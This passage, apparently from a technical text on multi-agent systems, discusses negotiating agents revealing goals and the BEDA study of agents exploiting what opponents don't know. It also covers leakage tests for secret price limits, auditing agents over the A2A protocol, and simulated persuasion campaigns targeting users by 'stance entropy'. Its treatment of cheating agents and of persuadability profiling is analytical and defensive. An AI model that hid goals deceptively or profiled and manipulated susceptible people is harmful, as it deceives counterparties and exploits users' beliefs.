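| Buyer and seller, all cases | Buyer | +2.2 |
| Both have goals, only B can ask and advise | A | +4.2 |
| The same | B | +0.2 |
| The same, when A underestimates and B overestimates | B | -1.8 |
| Both have goals, both can ask and advise | Both added together | +8.1 |

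A buyer that overestimates the value of what it wants makes a generous first offer, which the seller accepts, so the agents never discuss their goals. Discussing goals helps when bargaining would otherwise fail because one side undervalues what the other has, and the other side knows a cheaper way to achieve the goal. The average gains are modest. Pasquier and colleagues report a gain of 13.4 points for buyers when both sides underestimate, but only 4.3 points across all cases in which the buyer underestimates. These figures are hard to reconcile, since reframing never did worse in the buyer and seller setting, so the first gain should have raised the average to at least 6.7 points.

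When only B could advise, A benefited more, although only A had revealed its goals. B's losses came partly from the rules of the simulation. After taking advice, A reconsidered all its plans, while B discarded a plan after each failed attempt and could run out of them. Even with equal rules, advice occasionally did harm, because an agent that changes the order in which it tries its plans can miss the one combination that would have worked.

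The simulated agents followed the prescribed strategies, which limits what the results show about agents with a reason to cheat. Pasquier and colleagues list several ways to cheat, including hiding a goal, inventing one and recommending a bad alternative. They couldn't prove that agents would have no incentive to cheat, but they found no case in which an agent could easily work out that cheating would benefit it. Revealing a goal can also show how urgent it is. If the seller learns that the conference starts tomorrow, it knows that the buyer can't wait for a better price.

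The transport agent should therefore by default explain the purpose of a request when talks have stalled, and keep its limit and any deadline pressure private.

### Language-model agents with something to hide

A language model makes that default harder to enforce, since anything in its prompt can end up in a message. It can also benefit from what it infers about the other participant. *BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the designers of EB-MAS) measured this benefit. BEDA starts from a fixed list of possible facts. A small trained model estimates from the conversation which facts the speaker believes and which the other participant knows. A language model then writes the next message. To cooperate, it uses facts that both sides probably share; to compete, it uses facts that the speaker believes and the other participant probably doesn't know.

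In a game where a keeper tries to stop a burglar from finding a valuable figurine, GPT-4.1-nano scored 52.7 without the estimates and 73.3 with them. Qwen2.5 14B's score rose from 80.2 to 92.7. With random estimates, the two models scored 59.3 and 80.9, so most of the improvement depended on the estimates being informative. In Mutual Friends, a cooperative game, GPT-4's success rate rose from 75.0% to 82.5%.

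The same knowledge about a partner therefore helped agents both cooperate and compete. BEDA had to estimate this knowledge from the conversation, and an opponent that could read the other agent's record would presumably do better. The models were small or are now old, and newer ones may need less help. The experiment didn't count how often agents revealed secrets, so designers have to measure that in their own agents.

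1. Give the agent a secret limit, chosen at random from nine values between 110 and 190 euros. Have another agent try to find it out in 100 dialogues.
2. Count the dialogues in which the agent states the limit.
3. Remove those dialogues, and ask someone who doesn't know the limit to guess it from each remaining transcript. Guessing blindly would be right about 11% of the time. A much higher rate means that the agent is leaking the limit through hints or its pattern of offers.
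4. Repeat the test with the agent's written reasoning visible to the other agent. Compare the number of deals and the prices.

The last step needs both measures because more deals can still leave the agent's owner worse off, and a researcher who reported only the number of deals would call that better cooperation. Suppose an agent buying for its owner can pay up to 100 euros, and the seller's cost is 60. With its reasoning hidden, the agent makes 70 deals at an average of 80 euros. With its reasoning visible, it makes 85 deals at an average of 95. The two sides' combined gain rises from 2,800 to 3,400 euros, but the owner's share falls from 1,400 to 425.

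Designers can also keep the price limit out of the language model's input. The model proposes a price, and ordinary code checks it against the limit before the message goes out. The model can't state a number it has never read, although it may infer something about the limit from rejected proposals. It also can't plan around the limit, so it may waste time on proposals the code will reject.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol leaves closed

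When agents belong to different companies, the protocol between them affects what each can see. Google created the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets such agents find one another and delegate work. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* describes agents that can work together even when they share no memory, tools or context. The Linux Foundation (2025) took on the protocol as a project in June 2025, and Metavert's *A2A Protocol (Agent-to-Agent Protocol)* lists an announcement of its move to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

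The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes opacity a design principle, under which agents cooperate through declared capabilities and the information they exchange, "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The project's repository, *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol*, gives security and intellectual property as the reasons. In the delivery example, a rival that could read the transport company's agent's plans could copy how the company prices jobs, and an attacker who knew which sources the agent trusted would know whose messages to forge. Opacity also lets companies work together even if their agents store beliefs in different forms or store none.

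A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation lists what one agent receives from another: a card describing the other agent, a task identifier, the states the task passes through, and any output. The receiving agent does not see the other agent's memory, model, tools or internal plan.

Suppose the clinic, the depot and the transport company each run an agent and connect them through A2A. An auditor with all three companies' message logs can establish when the transport agent accepted the job and when the task failed, and she can build a commitment store from the messages. She can also compare both sides' logs of an exchange. If the depot's log contains a closure notice that is missing from the transport company's log, either the message got lost or someone changed a log. But she can't find out whether the transport agent believed the bridge was open or whether price decided the route, because the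 messages contain at most the agent's self-report.

The protocol allows the companies to give her more. The specification aims to support tracing and monitoring, and messages can carry structured data, so the companies could agree to attach an identifier and a source to each factual claim. They could also sign a contract that lets an auditor open the private records after a failure. To see the whole chain, she would need every company in it to agree. If a job passes through five companies and each has an 80% chance of opening its record, independently of the others, she has about a 33% chance of seeing them all. It is better to settle access before the work starts, while each company still wants the others' business.

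### When the record describes a person

Agents also keep beliefs about the people they talk to, who may not know the record exists and usually have no contract to protect them. The vulnerability scores in EB-MAS help it block manipulative messages, but Li and colleagues warn that inferring how stable or susceptible a user's beliefs are may threaten "mental privacy", beyond what ordinary data privacy covers. Suppose an agent records that a nurse accepts almost any claim with a senior doctor's name on it. That entry would be as useful to a salesperson as to an agent trying to protect her.

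A program can make this kind of inference from what people have already written in public. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, use profiles from a dataset of Reddit discussions. They calculate each user's "stance entropy", which measures how varied the person's past positions on a topic are, and treat a higher value as a sign that the person is easier to persuade. The standard formula is:

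`H = -sum of p log2(p)`

Here p is the share of a person's posts that take each position. A person's entropy is 0 if all ten of their posts favour a proposal, and 1 if five favour it and five oppose it. But someone who thinks carefully about each case may also write varied posts, so the score could be wrong about the people who are hardest to mislead.

He and colleagues gave such profiles to language models that played 200 people. They then added 80 agents that argued against the majority view for 50 rounds. The share opposed to capitalism finished at 35.2%, compared with 2.0% without the added agents. On feminism, the opposing share rose only from 0 to 0.5%. Compassionate arguments produced larger shifts across the population. Moral condemnation had a smaller total effect, but it disproportionately affected simulated people with strong prior commitments. Someone who knew how committed each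 person was could choose the style of argument to match.

All the participants were simulated, and the researchers had built persuadability into them. The agents also didn't pick out the most persuadable targets, so the results don't show how much a susceptibility score would add. They do show that a persuader might need little if a platform helped. In a simulated group of 50, one agent whose posts reached everybody raised the opposing share from 10.4% to 42.9%.

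Li and colleagues also worry that a platform could apply belief checks selectively to influence which evidence and sources its users find credible. If only a few companies control these systems, the gap between them and everyone else may widen. Each company would have a detailed model of its users' beliefs, but users would have no comparable view of the company's aims.

The safest option is not to store susceptibility scores for people. An agent can score its own beliefs for weakness and incoming messages for pressure without rating the person it is talking to. If it needs beliefs about a person, such as what the nurse already knows about the bridge, that person should be able to read and correct them.

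### Comparing ways to limit access

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs in inspectability |
|---|---|---|
| Separate public and private records | Limits and goals, from other agents | Anyone with only the public record can't tell a lie from a mistake |
| Access for auditors only | The private record, from everyone else | Others can't check the auditor's conclusions |
| Redaction | Particular names and figures | Explanations that depend on them have gaps |
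| Retention limits | Old personal and commercial data | Nobody can trace a fault that comes to light after deletion |

Separate records have the smallest drawback, because an inspector with access to both loses no information. They work best combined with auditor-only access, but the auditor needs to know that the owner hasn't rewritten the private record before showing it to her. A cryptographic fingerprint can establish this. At nine o'clock, the transport agent's software combines the entry `open(north_bridge)` with a long random number, computes a short code from the two, and sends only the code to the other agents. The random number prevents them from computing the codes for "open" and "closed" and seeing which one matches. After the failure, the owner gives the entry and the random number to the auditor, who repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. A match shows that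 the entry existed at nine and hasn't changed, but not that the agent used it.

If the owner redacts the agent's limit from a record, an inspector can't explain why the agent rejected the southern road. Replacing the figure with "over the limit" restores the explanation but reveals that the limit is below 160 euros. If the other side can keep proposing prices and see whether each is over the limit, it can halve the possible range each time. Seven answers are enough to find a limit between 100 and 200 euros to the nearest euro. The owner should give such answers only to an auditor, or restrict how many any other agent can get.

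Redacting a name can damage a record more than redacting a price. Without the nurse's name, the clinic's manager can't ask her what she saw. The company could replace her name with a code and let an auditor hold the key. Two reports from the same nurse would still share a code, so a program could avoid counting them as independent evidence.

Retention limits are the least selective way to control access, because they remove the evidence for every reader at once. In one of the simulations by He and colleagues, agents that withdrew after 30 rounds still left the opposing share 5.5 points higher at the end. An auditor who noticed such a shift late would need the old messages to find its cause. The owner can choose a limit based on how long past faults took to find. If 60% were found within 30 days and 95% within 90, deleting everything after 30 days would leave 40% of faults with no record,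 while deleting after 90 days would leave 5%. The owner can also set different limits for different entries. For example, the owner can delete the nurse's name and anything inferred about her first, but keep the closure notice and the agent's choice of road until the companies can no longer dispute the delivery.
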